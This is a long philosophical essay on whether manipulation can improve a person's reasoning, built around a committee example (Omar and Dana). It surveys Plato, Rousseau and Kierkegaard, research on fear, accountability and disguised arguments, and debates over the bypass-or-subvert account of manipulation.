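When Omar steers Dana to the first part alone, her inferences are good but her evidence is one-sided. Suppose, though, that closure would in fact leave many residents on the street. Her 40 percent confidence that it is harmless is then closer to the truth than the confidence she would have reached from the full report. Omar has given her a more accurate belief by giving her a less representative sample of the evidence, but it would be odd to praise him for improving her reasoning.

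The result can also depend on the time span considered. Cohen quotes the medieval philosopher Maimonides, who held that a teacher must sometimes give students a simplified and "somewhat inaccurate notion" of a hard subject because they need it to understand an easier one. The students believe something false for a while, but understand more in the end because of it. Cohen thinks we tend not to call this manipulation when we consider the learning process as a whole. The lie in variant (c) is different because it only gets Dana to open the report and doesn't help her understand the shelter.

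All four kinds of improvement are relative to what would have happened otherwise. If Omar had said nothing, Dana would have voted based on the summary. If he had asked her to read the report, she might have done so, in which case his remark improved her reasoning no more than a request would have. The basic case doesn't specify whether a request would have worked.

Inference matters most on the bypass-or-subvert view, and people can exercise every rational capacity on Gorin's list perfectly well even when the evidence they reason from is poorly selected. Dana also wants to make the right decision, so she would take little comfort in having reasoned perfectly from the half of the report that Omar picked out.

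### Shame, staged lessons and deception in older texts

The idea that people may be wiser for having been deceived goes back to ancient Greece. *Søren Kierkegaards Skrifter* (2002), the Danish scholarly edition of the philosopher's works, attributes a saying to this effect to the orator Gorgias. In the *Gorgias*, the dialogue Plato named after him, Socrates makes people think by making them ashamed.

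In the *Gorgias*, an ambitious young Athenian called Callicles argues that the best life is one of large appetites and the means to satisfy them, because pleasure and the good are the same. Socrates asks whether someone who spends his life scratching an itch lives happily, then gives a sexual example that an Athenian of Callicles' class would find disgraceful. Callicles asks Socrates if he isn't ashamed to bring the conversation to such things. Socrates replies that the shame belongs to the view that anyone who enjoys himself is happy, whatever he enjoys. Callicles holds out for a while to avoid contradicting himself, but after further argument he says that of course some pleasures are better than others.

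The shame makes Callicles notice a consequence of his own view, and the arguments that follow give him grounds for changing it. The shame may also be fitting, as in variant (a), if he feels it because he already believes that some pleasures are contemptible. Earlier in the dialogue, however, Callicles complains that the two previous speakers lost to Socrates only because they were ashamed to say what they really thought, and so granted premises they did not believe. If he is right, shame interfered with the argument itself rather than leading them to the evidence, as rivalry would if it determined Dana's conclusion. The method does not fully succeed with Callicles either. He grows sullen and says near the end that Socrates seems to speak well but has not quite convinced him.

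In Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Emile* (1762), a treatise on education in the form of a story, a tutor stages whole scenes for his pupil. When Emile asks what use it is to know about the position of the sun, the tutor drops the subject. The next day he takes the boy for a walk in the forest north of the town of Montmorency and lets him believe that they are lost. Emile, hungry and in tears, works out that shadows point north at noon, that the town must therefore lie in the opposite direction, and that they can get home in time for a meal. The false impression and the hunger give him a reason to care about the question. His reasoning is sound, though he relies heavily on the tutor's leading questions.

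Another of Rousseau's lessons comes closer to a lasting improvement. To get a lazy boy to run, a tutor has other children race for cakes until the boy wants to join in. The tutor then lays out courses of unequal length and lets the boy choose his own. The boy chooses badly, discovers the trick and complains. The tutor answers that he was free to take the shortest. So the boy starts pacing out the distances, and in time learns to judge them by eye almost as well as a surveyor. Dana reads one report and may neglect the next, but this boy, partly by discovering the trick, has learned a skill he can use without the tutor or the cakes.

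Rousseau is open about the power this gives the tutor, and advises that the child should always believe he is the master while the tutor really is. Emile reasons for himself, but only about situations the tutor has chosen, and he can't notice what the tutor leaves out. Omar's selective remark has the same problem, but the tutor's selection lasts for Emile's whole childhood.

Kierkegaard claimed to have misled his readers for their own good. He thought most people in Denmark were under the illusion that they were Christians, when in fact they lived for other things. So he began by publishing literary works about love and pleasure, many under invented names, to reach people through what already interested them. He explained the strategy in *The Point of View for My Activity as an Author* (*Synspunktet for min Forfatter-Virksomhed*), which he wrote in 1848 and his brother published after his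 death.

Kierkegaard writes in one of its section headings that to lead a person somewhere, one must first find him where he is and begin there. In another, he writes that the one thing one can still do for someone who will not follow is to compel him to become aware. He adds that people who have become aware must judge, but that the author cannot control their judgment, which may be the opposite of what he hoped. The committee case has the same two stages. Omar can get Dana to open the report, but if he has not selected the evidence, he cannot decide what she concludes from it.

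Kierkegaard called this deceiving people "into the truth" and described its difference from deceiving them out of it as Socratic. *Søren Kierkegaards Skrifter* (2012) does not identify a particular passage in Plato that he might have had in mind. In his lecture notes on communication, in the same edition, he argues that moral and religious teaching needs a deception to separate teacher and learner, so that each has to live by the truth on his own account.

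In *Kierkegaard on Indirect Communication, the Crowd, and a Monstrous Illusion*, Antony Aumann defines one kind of indirect communication by three conditions. The teacher gives the learner some guidance, the learner does not rely on the teacher's authority, and the teacher neither states nor implies what the learner should conclude. His main example is Kierkegaard's *Either/Or*, in which two characters defend rival ways of life and nobody declares a winner. Kierkegaard published it under a pseudonym and deceived the people of Copenhagen into thinking he was an idler who could not have written such a book. Aumann says Kierkegaard meant these tactics to force readers to work out for themselves which character was right.

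In the basic committee case, Omar meets all three conditions. He guides Dana to the report, she takes nothing on his word except the fact about her rival, and he does not hint at how she should vote. When he steers her to the first part alone, he arguably breaks the third condition without stating any opinion, because he has largely determined what she will conclude. Aumann finds that Kierkegaard's arguments show that indirect methods are more useful for Kierkegaard's purposes than direct ones, but do not show that they are necessary. Omar's case likewise does not show that he needs to be indirect, unless he has good grounds for thinking that Dana would ignore a plain request.

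Kierkegaard's account of his strategy is open to doubt. Joakim Garff, in *The Eyes of Argus*, sums up the problem as "I am a deceiver. Believe me!" Kierkegaard recalls that while he was correcting the proofs of *Either/Or*, he would go to the theatre for five or ten minutes so that people would keep thinking he was a loafer. About a page and a half later he assures his readers that he spent part of every day in prayer. Garff asks how they can know that this is not another pose. Later in his account, Kierkegaard concedes that calling the literary works a deception credits him with slightly too much conscious planning. So the works are better evidence that he had the idea of deceiving people into the truth than that he carried it out. Garff also quotes a remark from Kierkegaard's journals that a fisherman does not tell the fish that the bait is bait. Some forms of manipulation do depend on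 such concealment, but Rousseau's runner got better at judging distances after he had seen through the trick.

### Michael and Rachel

Kierkegaard wrote under pseudonyms partly so that readers would not let their opinion of him decide the question. In Cohen's example, Michael similarly hides his plans and his enthusiasm from Rachel so that she will not reject his advice out of contrariness.

Michael recommends the master's degree only because it is best for Rachel, and Cohen stresses that Michael shares her aim. If this is manipulation, then manipulation requires neither selfishness nor bad advice. As with Freud's therapist, Cohen holds that a good outcome does not rule out a manipulative process. He describes manipulators as getting inside a person's "mental machinery" and operating it. Michael does plan his tone of voice around a quirk in Rachel's psychology, but planning around someone's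 psychology is not always manipulative. A teacher may keep her own politics out of a classroom debate because she knows that some pupils would copy her and others would rebel, and few people would call her manipulative. Cohen's verdict on Michael is therefore less secure than it would be on someone who set out to trigger Rachel's compulsion.

Michael's silence also deprives Rachel of evidence. His plan to follow his own advice is a reason for her to trust it, since people seldom enrol in a degree course they think worthless. He hides the plan so that she will respond sensibly to the rest of the evidence, and her inferences improve because she has less to go on. Omar, in the basic case, gives Dana more evidence, but he does so by provoking the weakness that he knows she has.

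## Can biases and emotions really be used to make people reason better?

The example stipulates that Dana reads the report carefully once Omar's remark has stung her. Real people may react quite differently when they are stung, frightened or misled. To find out, an experimenter has to apply the influence to only one of two groups, give both the same information, and assess effort, inference, evidence and accuracy separately. Few experiments do all of this. The closest ones use fear, the prospect of having to justify oneself and, in one case, outright deception.

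### Frightening music in a campaign advertisement

Much of the research on fear in politics tests the theory of affective intelligence, which George Marcus and colleagues set out in 2000. On this theory, people have two emotional systems that adjust how they think. While things go well, enthusiasm keeps them following their habits and loyalties. When they notice a threat, anxiety interrupts those habits and makes them pay attention and reconsider. If this is right, a politician who frightens voters may also be making them more thoughtful. Survey results fit the theory, but they cannot establish that anxiety causes the reconsidering, because people may become anxious as a result of falling out with their own party.

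In *Striking a Responsive Chord*, Brader (2005) tested the theory experimentally during the 1998 Democratic primary for governor of Massachusetts, between Scott Harshbarger and Patricia McGovern. He recruited 286 adults, told them he was studying what people learn from television news, and showed them half of a local news programme with a campaign advertisement in the break. In the fear experiment, 118 of them saw advertisements with a gloomy script about issues such as education, crime and drugs. One group heard the script without music over bland pictures of local communities and government buildings, while the other heard it with tense, discordant music over grainy black-and-white pictures of violence and drug use.

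The music and pictures gave viewers no further reason to prefer either candidate, so they are a lever in the relevant sense. Viewers could see and hear them, but nobody explained their purpose. They were also more than a reminder of crime and drugs, since the script had already mentioned both to everyone. Still, crime is a reasonable thing to fear, so this lever is more fitting than the one in variant (b), where Dana goes to the report because copies are scarce.

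The frightened viewers remembered the advertisement no better than the others did. But when Brader asked everyone to list the news stories they had seen, the frightened viewers were more likely to mention a report on schools, the story closest to the advertisement's theme. The difference was 21 percentage points, or about thirteen of the 63 people in the frightened group. Memory for unrelated stories did not change. More of the frightened viewers also wanted to hear about related issues, though that result could easily be due to chance. Paying more attention is a kind of effort, and the increase here was fairly innocent, since the report on schools was ordinary news and not part of the sponsor's message.

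Brader also estimated how much viewers' choices depended on different factors. He measured how strongly each factor predicted their choice and divided that by the total for all of them. Without the fear cues, viewers' preference before the advertisement made up 21 percent of the total, and their opinions of the candidates' personal qualities and handling of issues made up 46 percent. With the cues, the earlier preference fell to 2 percent and those opinions rose to 75 percent. Brader calls this "bottom-up" reasoning, and of his findings it looks most like an improvement in inference.

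But giving less weight to one's earlier view is not always better reasoning. Dana began with odds of 4 to 1 that closing the shelter would be harmless, and the full report brought her to 2 to 1, or 67 percent. If fright had made her discard her starting view and begin from even odds, the same report would have taken her to 1 to 2, or 33 percent. Whether that is an improvement depends on how good her reasons were for the original 4 to 1. In Massachusetts, the earlier preferences often rested on little knowledge, since only 30 percent of all participants could name their candidate beforehand, so perhaps little was lost. The opinions that replaced them are also open to suspicion, because Brader asked people for their opinions of public figures after they had watched an advertisement that promoted one candidate and attacked the other.

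The effect on votes is harder to defend. The fear cues raised the share of viewers who moved to the sponsor, from indifference or from the other candidate, by 26 percentage points. Brader had made two versions of each advertisement, identical except that he swapped the candidates' names. A message that would be the same whichever candidate was better is no evidence about which one is better. It multiplies both numbers in Dana's odds by one. Brader's figure combines the two versions, but if the cues worked for both candidates, at least one set of viewers moved towards the worse choice. The music that made people notice the school report also made them easier to win over with a script that fitted either candidate.

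A companion experiment with 116 people used a hopeful script, with or without uplifting music and warm pictures of children. The cheerful cues raised the share who definitely intended to vote by 29 points, but they also made people rely more on the preference they already had, whose share of the total rose from 14 to 37 percent. Recall of the school report fell from 22 to 9 percent, though that difference is statistically weak. The contrast counts against the simpler explanation that music and pictures just make an advertisement more gripping. It also means an emotional appeal can make people more involved in a decision and less inclined to rethink it.

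### Where anxious people look

Brader's viewers all saw the same news, but outside a laboratory people choose what to read, and anxiety affects the choice. Gadarian and Albertson (2014), in *Anxiety, Immigration, and the Search for Information*, made some participants anxious about immigration and then let them look for further information on a mock news site. *Anxiety and Democratic Citizenship* (2015), by the same two political scientists, reports that the anxious participants chose more stories about immigration than the others did. They were drawn in particular to stories that linked immigrants to crime or undeserved benefits, and they were more likely to remember those stories and agree with them.

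The influence here was hardly hidden, because the experimenters asked people to list their own worries. It is also hard to call this exploiting a bias, at least at first, since worry about a public issue is an ordinary reason to read about it. The bias appears when people then put in more effort and come away with more lopsided evidence, much as Dana would if Omar steered her to the chapter on the other shelter, though here nobody had to steer them.

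Political loyalty complicates the result. Anxious Democrats and Republicans were equally likely to read the threatening stories, but only the anxious Republicans were more likely to recall and agree with them. Albertson and Gadarian suggest that the effect of anxiety may have worn off, or that recall and agreement involve more than choosing what to read. Either way, people's political loyalties still shaped what they took from the stories, contrary to what affective intelligence predicts.

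Albertson and Gadarian also tried advertisements against immigration, with frightening music. The advertisements didn't change Democrats' views, but Democrats who had listed their own worries moved towards the views of anxious Republicans. The researchers conclude that anxiety persuades best by "less overtly persuasive means", which is a difficulty for anyone who hopes to use fear openly and for good ends. Brader's advertisements may have worked so well because both of his candidates were Democrats and party loyalty gave viewers no reason to resist.

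Fear can lead people to look for reassurance. The University of Florida's *How Feeling Threatened Biases Our Internet Searches* (2016) describes experiments by Hannah Greving and Kai Sassenberg in which people who felt threatened picked out and recalled reassuring information and ignored warning signs. Perhaps people look for threats when they hope to avoid them and for comfort when they have no such hope, but in either case we can't assume that a frightened reader will look at both sides. Clifford and Jerit (2018) compared disgust with anxiety in reactions to epidemics and found that disgust made people learn less and look for less information about the threat. A health official who shows gory symptoms to make people read a leaflet may therefore put them off reading it.

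Larger reviews suggest the average benefit is small. In *The Associations Between Discrete Emotions and Political Learning*, Graf, Donath and colleagues (2024) combined 486 results from 66 publications, with more than 100,000 participants. They counted attention, knowledge, discussion and searching for information all as learning. The correlations they found with emotions that stir people up, such as anger and enthusiasm, ranged from 0.05 to 0.13, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

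In a preprint of the same analysis, Graf and colleagues give separate figures for the experiments, which are better evidence of cause. The correlation with learning was 0.06 for anxiety, with a margin of error that includes zero, and 0.11 for anger, or about one percent of the variation in learning. The higher figure for anger is surprising, because in affective intelligence theory it is anxiety that makes people learn, and several earlier studies had found that angry people search less. Graf and colleagues add that angry people may be learning mainly to defend what they already think. If so, anger increases their effort without making the evidence they gather any less one-sided.

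Funck and Lau's *A Meta‐Analytic Assessment of the Effects of Emotions on Political Information Search* is more discouraging still. It finds weak but reliable links between emotions and searching when people report their own searching, but the links with anxiety and enthusiasm disappear when researchers measure it objectively. So anxious people seem to overstate how much they look things up, or to intend to do more than they do. This matters for the whole field because 63 percent of the results in Graf's preprint come from self-reports and only 17 percent from observed behaviour. Funck and Lau also find little reliable evidence that emotions make voters rely less on rules of thumb and more on evidence, the most promising result of Brader's experiment.

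Jonathan Ladd and Gabriel Lenz argued in 2008 that emotions towards candidates may simply rationalise preferences people already have. Brader (2011), in *The Political Relevance of Emotions*, replied that they took too narrow a view of both the theory and the evidence. His own experiment escapes their objection in one respect, because he assigned the music at random, so it cannot have resulted from anyone's preferences. But a single experiment with 118 people, however well designed, does not outweigh two reviews that find so little on average.

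### Expecting to explain oneself

The prospect of debating a better-prepared rival is part of what stings Dana. Psychologists call the expectation of having to justify one's views to others "accountability". The evidence that it improves reasoning is stronger, though only under particular conditions.

In *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and two colleagues distinguished three responses to accountability. People who know what their audience thinks, and have not yet committed themselves, save effort by moving towards the audience's view. People who do not know what the audience thinks cannot do that, so they look for objections someone might raise, which Tetlock calls "preemptive self-criticism". People who have already committed themselves put their effort into defending their position.

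In a study published in 1983, Tetlock compared people who knew the political views of the person they would answer to with people who didn't. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, those who knew they would answer to a liberal or a conservative shifted their stated views toward that person's, but their thinking became no more complex. Those who didn't know kept their positions, but thought in more complex ways and appeared to anticipate counterarguments.

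Complexity is somewhere between effort and inference. Someone who considers more objections has usually worked harder, but may still give them the wrong weight. A study in which people judged a murder trial comes closer to testing inference. Accountability made them less likely to interpret the evidence through a theory they already held, but only if they knew before seeing it that they would have to explain themselves. Omar could cause trouble by handing over the report in two instalments, but Dana's early impression should affect how she reads the rest less if she expects questions from the start.

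In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock stressed that accountability improves judgment only under narrow conditions. People must expect to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they do not know, and they must feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. He said that "most forms of accountability" do not improve judgment and choice. Hall (2015), reviewing the research, cites Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 finding that accountability can weaken biases or strengthen them, and lists studies linking it to wasted resources, flawed performance reviews and more stereotyping by age.

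The conditions are also hard to meet at work, where people generally know what their superiors and clients want to hear. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with staff from several advertising agencies, simulated a meeting about the text of an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to stress whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. A councillor who must explain her vote to angry neighbours is in much the same position.

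It is unclear how much of this is manipulation. Telling committee members in advance that they will have to explain their votes seems like reminding them of a duty they already have. The influence is not hidden, and wanting to give a good account of oneself is not obviously a bias. But the method works at least partly through people's fear of looking foolish. *How does accountability reduce self-enhancement?* describes an experiment on why people rate themselves less generously when they expect to justify the rating. Expecting to be evaluated turned their attention to their own weaknesses. This is close to what Omar does to Dana. It could also make a person's estimate of herself less accurate if she had rightly thought well of herself.

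An organiser has to hide only the audience's opinion. A chair who wants committee members to think for themselves might hide her own view of the shelter until they have voted, just as Michael hid his plans from Rachel. If she announced a debate that she did not intend to hold, she would also be relying on a false impression, and it would probably have the same effect on how they prepared.

### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

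The closest match to manipulation that improves reasoning is an experiment in which researchers plainly deceived the participants. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, suspected that people examine other people's arguments more strictly than their own. Participants solved reasoning problems and gave an argument for each answer. Later they evaluated arguments that other people had supposedly given about the same problems, but one of these was the participant's own.

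Among those who did not notice, 56 percent in one experiment and 58 percent in another rejected their own argument. Rejecting one's own arguments is an improvement only if they are bad. The finding is encouraging because people were more likely to reject their arguments for wrong answers than for right ones. Because reasoning problems have correct answers, these experiments can measure how well people reason, which research on voters can rarely do.

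The deception gives people a false belief about who wrote the argument but not about the problem, much as Omar in variant (c) lies about the rival but not about the shelter. It is unusual, though, because it sets one bias against another. People go easy on arguments they think are their own, and the false label removes that leniency. This could be described as exploiting their harshness towards strangers or as shielding them from their partiality towards themselves, but either way they end up applying standards they already have.

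*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Discover's report on the study, points out a weakness: about half of the participants said afterwards that they had noticed the trick, and the researchers left them out of the final analysis. If 56 percent of the remaining half rejected their own argument, that is only about 28 percent of everyone who took part. The people who noticed also tended to have done well on the problems, so the deception worked best on weaker or less attentive reasoners. Discover suggests, sceptically, that some participants were not paying much attention. That could explain why they failed to recognise their own words, but it does not explain why they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones.

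The same pattern makes the method fragile. It depends on concealment and tends to fail with careful people, who might resent the attempt. It also corrects only one judgment at a time. A teacher could use it once to show students how lenient they are with themselves, then explain what she had done, hoping they would be stricter in future. They might keep the benefit even after knowing about the trick, as Rousseau's runner did, but testing this would require a further experiment.

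### How realistic is the committee case?

None of these experiments uses rivalry, but the research on accountability indicates when Omar's remark is likely to work as described. It is more likely to work if Dana doesn't know what her rival thinks of the report. If Omar had added that her rival now opposes closure, Dana could have adopted or attacked that position, and she would have had less reason to work out her own. If she had already spoken publicly for closure, she would be tempted to read the report only for arguments to support her position. It would also help if she expected to discuss the report with the whole committee, including members whose opinions she couldn't guess.

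The evidence for fear and anger is much less favourable. These emotions sometimes draw attention to a subject, but their average effect on learning is slight, and the added attention often goes to one side of the question. If Omar frightened Dana about crime near the shelter, she might read more about it but understand it less well. The disguised argument is the only one of these methods that has been directly tested for whether it helps people tell good arguments from bad, and it doesn't give them new evidence.

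Weak average effects matter less in the dispute over definitions than in a practical decision, because one clear counterexample would refute the bypass-or-subvert view even if the same lever failed with nine people out of ten. Trouche and colleagues show that a lever can improve inference in real people, but it is still disputed whether using it is manipulation that neither bypasses nor subverts their reason. Someone who proposes to use such levers on the public needs good average effects, and fear and anger don't have them. Unlike a campaign that plays the same music to everyone, Omar knows Dana well enough to guess how she will react, although he could use that knowledge equally well to make her reason badly.

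## Can the bypass account explain these cases after all?

A defender of the bypass-or-subvert view can grant that Dana reads the report closely and reasons well about it. They can still argue that Omar bypassed her judgment before she opened the report, or that he never manipulated her. Alternatively, they can give up the definition but keep part of the idea behind it.

### Dana's decision to read the report

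A defender of the bypass account can say that Omar bypassed Dana's judgment about whether to read the report, and that her careful thinking afterwards doesn't undo this. Dana has limited time, and she would normally use her judgment to decide how to spend it. Omar got her to read the report by stinging her pride, rather than by arguing that it deserved an evening.

The charge is false on the strict definition Gorin uses, because Omar's remark engages her rational capacities to some extent. She has to understand it and infer that her rival will come to the meeting better prepared. A looser charge is more plausible. If she already knew that the chair and two other members had read the report, and she didn't care, she wasn't responding to how useful the report was.

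Douglas, in *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too*, distinguishes two complaints that people often confuse. One is that an influence works through an irrational process in the target. The other is that it leaves the target's thinking less rational than it would otherwise have been. An influence can do the first without the second, and Douglas allows that it might even make someone less rational briefly but more rational in the long run. Dana's evening fits this description fairly well.

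Douglas also points out that such complaints can concern every process between the influence and the decision, or only the processes close to the decision. Applied to bypassing, this gives two forms of the defender's view:

- The any-step claim: manipulation always bypasses reason at some step on the way to the target's decision.
- The decision claim: manipulation always bypasses the target's reasoning about the decision itself, which in Dana's case is how to vote on the shelter.

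A defender can add "or subverts" to either claim without affecting the argument.

The committee case doesn't refute the any-step claim, since Omar arguably bypassed Dana's judgment when he got her to open the report. But people often take steps like this, such as highlighting a paragraph, raising their voices to be heard across a room or printing a warning in red. Cohen mentions a friendly pat on the shoulder that encourages a colleague at a difficult moment. Even plain argument depends on processes that aren't rational. In one of Douglas's examples, canteen staff in a prison tell prisoners that spinach contains a lot of vitamins. This surely treats the prisoners as rational, yet it works partly by making their eardrums vibrate.

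A defender can exclude eardrums by counting only psychological steps. That doesn't exclude the raised voice, because people turn towards a sudden noise before thinking about whether to. It is hard to see how else anyone could get attention. If Omar had to win Dana's attention by giving her a reason to attend, he would already need her attention to give her that reason.

These examples don't show that the any-step claim is false, because it is a claim only about manipulation. But they make it almost uninformative, since if nearly every attempt to persuade someone begins by going around their judgment, it is no surprise that manipulation does too. The claim doesn't explain how Omar differs from a librarian with a highlighter, or what might be wrong with what he did. The bypass-or-subvert view was attractive because it seemed to explain both.

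The obvious repair is to count only steps at which the persuader exploits a weakness. Dana's rivalry would count, and so would her liking for scarce things in variant (b), but turning towards a loud noise would not, because it is usually sensible. This sorts the cases better, but only by replacing the idea of bypassing with that of exploiting a weakness. It also leaves out some manipulation through fitting emotions. In variant (a), Omar may manipulate Dana by choosing his moment shrewdly, but her unease is not a weakness.

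Another repair would count an appeal to a motive as bypassing reason only if the target is unaware of that motive. Eric Cave calls such appeals "motive manipulation", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses adding them to the list of ways to bypass reason. Cave doesn't hold that all manipulation is like this, and the committee case suggests he is right not to, because Dana may know that she hates to be outdone. In variant (f), she told Omar so herself.

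The decision claim avoids the trouble with highlighters, because a highlighted paragraph leaves readers free to reason about what it says. But Omar's remark also leaves Dana free to reason about the shelter, so if he manipulated her, the decision claim is false.

It is also too lenient, as Douglas's thought experiment about a thirst drug illustrates. Canteen staff think the prisoners drink too little, so they spray the air with a hormone that makes people thirsty. In one version, the prisoners feel thirsty, consider whether they would like some water and decide for themselves. The last stage is rational, but Douglas finds it plausible that the staff have still failed to treat the prisoners as rational agents.

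Suppose, similarly, that Omar slips a drug into Dana's coffee that makes her intensely curious for an evening, and she spends the evening studying the report with perfect care. The decision claim implies that he hasn't bypassed anything relevant. This is awkward for people whose standard example of bypassing is a device that acts directly on the brain.

A better defense separates Dana's decision to read the report from her decision about how to vote. In the basic case, Omar wanted her to read the report and didn't mind how she voted. If he manipulated her into anything, it was into reading, and he bypassed her judgment about whether to read. Nobody manipulated her into voting as she did. The manipulation and the improvement are then both real, but they concern different decisions, so the case is not a counterexample. The same defense covers the drugged coffee case. It is also substantive,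 since it implies that nobody can manipulate you into doing something by getting you to reason well about whether to do it.

Variant (d) is harder for this answer to handle, because in it Omar wants Dana's vote. If she insists on 75 percent confidence before closing the shelter, the full report turns her against closure, and Omar gets the vote he wanted by provoking her rivalry. If he manipulated her into that vote, the answer fails, because she reasoned soundly about how to vote.

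When Dana learns what Omar did, she might well complain that he manipulated her into voting his way. But if asked whether she regrets the vote, she could say that the residents' evidence persuaded her and still does. It seems more accurate to say that Omar manipulated her into reading something he expected to change her mind. The defender can therefore keep the answer, but it doesn't explain what happens if Omar prods her for years to read only the reports that help him. On that answer, he has still manipulated her only into reading them, which leaves out the drift of her opinions towards his own.

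### If she reasoned better, was she manipulated?

A bolder defender will deny that Omar manipulated Dana into anything. Dennett's account of manipulation in *Erasmus* (2012), an essay for the award of the Erasmus Prize, supports this. According to Kamphorst and Kalis (2014), in *Why having one's rationality openly exploited might be considered manipulation*, he held that influence on a person's decision is not manipulative so long as the person's rationality is involved.

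By this test, Omar is not manipulating anyone in the basic case. Unfortunately, the test also seems to imply that most guilt trips are not manipulative, and that the doctor who quotes a death rate to his ninety-year-old patient is not manipulating him.

Kamphorst and Kalis object that the test is at best incomplete. How a person reasons, and so which reasons she ends up endorsing, always depends partly on many things that other people can control. In the committee case, for example, when Omar steers Dana to the first part of the report, her rationality is fully involved, and she ends at 40 percent instead of 67 because of what he picked out. Kamphorst and Kalis conclude that an appeal to rationality alone cannot separate manipulation from mere influence. They are right about Dennett's test, but their objection applies less to the basic case, in which Omar selects nothing and Dana reads the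 whole report.

A stricter test would require the influence to improve the target's reasoning, not just involve it. Robert Noggle takes a similar view. The doctor with the death rate fails this test, as he should, and Omar passes. But the test may protect the bypass-or-subvert view by changing what "manipulation" means. If we deny that Omar manipulated Dana only because she reasoned better afterwards, we rule out by definition any case of manipulation that improves reasoning.

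We can check whether the test has independent support by asking when its result is settled. Suppose the result depends on how Dana reads the report. Omar makes his remark over coffee in the afternoon, and she reads the report that evening. By this test, he manipulated her if her rivalry takes over and she spends the night hunting for a mistake that her rival missed, but not if she reads the report well. He said the same words for the same reason in both cases, so it is strange that whether he manipulated her should depend on what she did hours later.

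Perhaps the test should depend on Omar's aim, so that he didn't manipulate Dana if he was trying to help her reason better. This fits the basic case, but it doesn't excuse him in variant (e), where he wants only her vote and would be just as pleased if she cast it out of spite. Dana still happens to read carefully and reason well in that variant, so if he manipulated her, manipulation improved her reasoning. A defender of the bypass account can avoid this result by requiring manipulation to have both a bad aim and a bad effect, but then careless or selfish people don't count as manipulators whenever their targets happen to think well.

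Rejecting every revision of this kind would be unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia allows that a well-supported theory might lead people to change their minds about whether particular tactics are manipulative. Physicists and biologists have corrected the everyday use of words in the same way. But a theory has to explain other cases well before it can justify such a revision, and the bypass-or-subvert view already has difficulty explaining smiles, suits and nagging.

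There is also a positive reason to think that good reasoning and manipulation are compatible. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that nudged people can reason well, because many of the rules of thumb that nudges rely on are good ones and people can set them aside when they see a better way to reason. He notes that this raises a distinct worry about manipulation, which is that the designers of a nudge can count on people to guide themselves towards the designers' ends. Omar does this in variant (d). He needs Dana to think well about a document that he knows favours his side, and her competence makes the plan reliable.

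### Levers that give reasons

Defenders of the bypass account can also draw on a different reply from Neil Levy's work. If the means of influence itself gives the target a reason, the persuader has not bypassed the target's judgment, even at the first step. *Nudges in a post-truth world* (Levy 2017) uses the term "nudges to reason" for nudges that change people's minds by making them more responsive to genuine evidence.

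His main example is the correction of political myths. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler found that conservatives were more willing to accept a correction about Barack Obama's policies when it came from a conservative think tank through a conservative news channel. When the think tank and the channel were liberal, the correction made conservatives view Obama more negatively. In another study, Republicans who corrected myths about Obama's health law persuaded both liberals and conservatives. Someone correcting a myth can therefore choose the messenger with care.

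Levy argues that people ought to consider who is speaking, in reply to the objection that evidence has the same weight whoever reports it and that choosing the messenger therefore exploits a bias. Someone with a good record deserves more trust than someone who is often wrong, and someone who admits an unwelcome fact has probably seen strong evidence for it. Weighing testimony in this way is part of reasoning, so a persuader who relies on it is appealing to reason.

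Levy proposes that a process is a proper part of reasoning when it "regularly and reliably supports better deliberation", either in general or on a particular kind of subject. He rejects the more familiar test of whether people would endorse the influence if they knew about it, because people understand so little about how they reason. Emotions can meet his standard. The neurologist Antonio Damasio found that people with certain emotional deficits make bad decisions or struggle to make easy ones, and Levy suggests that feelings help by narrowing down the options worth considering.

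In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019), Levy extends the argument beyond nudges that improve people's response to evidence to well-designed nudges in general. He thinks people treat a default or prominently placed option as an implicit recommendation, and that following a recommendation is often rational. In an experiment he discusses, 54 percent of lung specialists ordered a scan for a patient. When other specialists learned that a doctor had already ordered the scan, only 29 percent cancelled it. The researchers attributed the difference to bias, but Levy points out that another doctor's opinion is evidence.

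This is a minority view. In *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, Grundmann describes nudging in the usual way, as steering people without giving them reasons. Grundmann holds that nudges can lead people who ignore evidence to true beliefs by triggering automatic mechanisms, sometimes even biases. On that description, the fact that someone ends up with a true belief doesn't show that they received a reason.

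Douglas argues against Levy that to follow a recommendation, people must recognise it and not merely imagine it. He describes a woman who thinks, whenever she sees a receipt on the ground, that someone has dropped it to recommend the shop. If someone once did, she would be right only by luck. Shoppers who choose the food at eye level may be in the same position if they would choose it however it came to be there.

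The evidence counts against Levy here. In a field experiment at a train station, researchers repositioned food to influence people's choices. Only 3 of 91 people correctly identified this influence, and the repositioning worked equally well whether or not the researchers had disclosed their purpose. If people were following a recommendation, one might expect them to respond more strongly when they learned that the placement was a recommendation. Levy could answer that people already assume shops display what they want to recommend, so they learn nothing new from the disclosure. A better test would be to tell shoppers that the food had been arranged at random and see whether the effect disappeared.

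Levy could also retreat to the weaker claim that a nudge gives people a reason if they respond to it only when they have that reason. In *Nudgeability*, a review of the evidence on nudges, de Ridder, Kroese and van Gestel (2021) concluded that people cannot be nudged into something they do not want. That suggests people filter nudges in some way, though what they want is not always what they have reason to do.

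Douglas thinks this weaker idea is too permissive. Suppose the thirst drug works better on prisoners who are more dehydrated. Their response then tracks their reasons for drinking quite closely, so by this standard the staff have given them a reason by spraying a hormone at them. Few people would accept that description, and a defender of the bypass-or-subvert view should be especially reluctant to, because it counts direct interference with the body as an appeal to reason.

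### Pride and the fear of loss

Even if Levy is right about messengers, pride may not work in the same way. Omar's remark does contain reasons, since it is evidence that the report is worth reading and a warning about the debate. But Levy claims, in a 2019 passage quoted by Douglas, that nudges change behaviour "in virtue of being reasons", so it isn't enough for a reason to be present if something else changes the behaviour.

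If Dana were treating her rival's choice as evidence about the report, the chair's choice should have moved her too. The disadvantage in debate is a better candidate for her reason, because the rival is the person most likely to expose her. One test is what Dana would have done if Omar had mentioned a report on the town's drains, which will never come up in the debate. If she would have stayed up with that one too, the sting wasn't responding to her reasons, but if she would have ignored it, perhaps it was.

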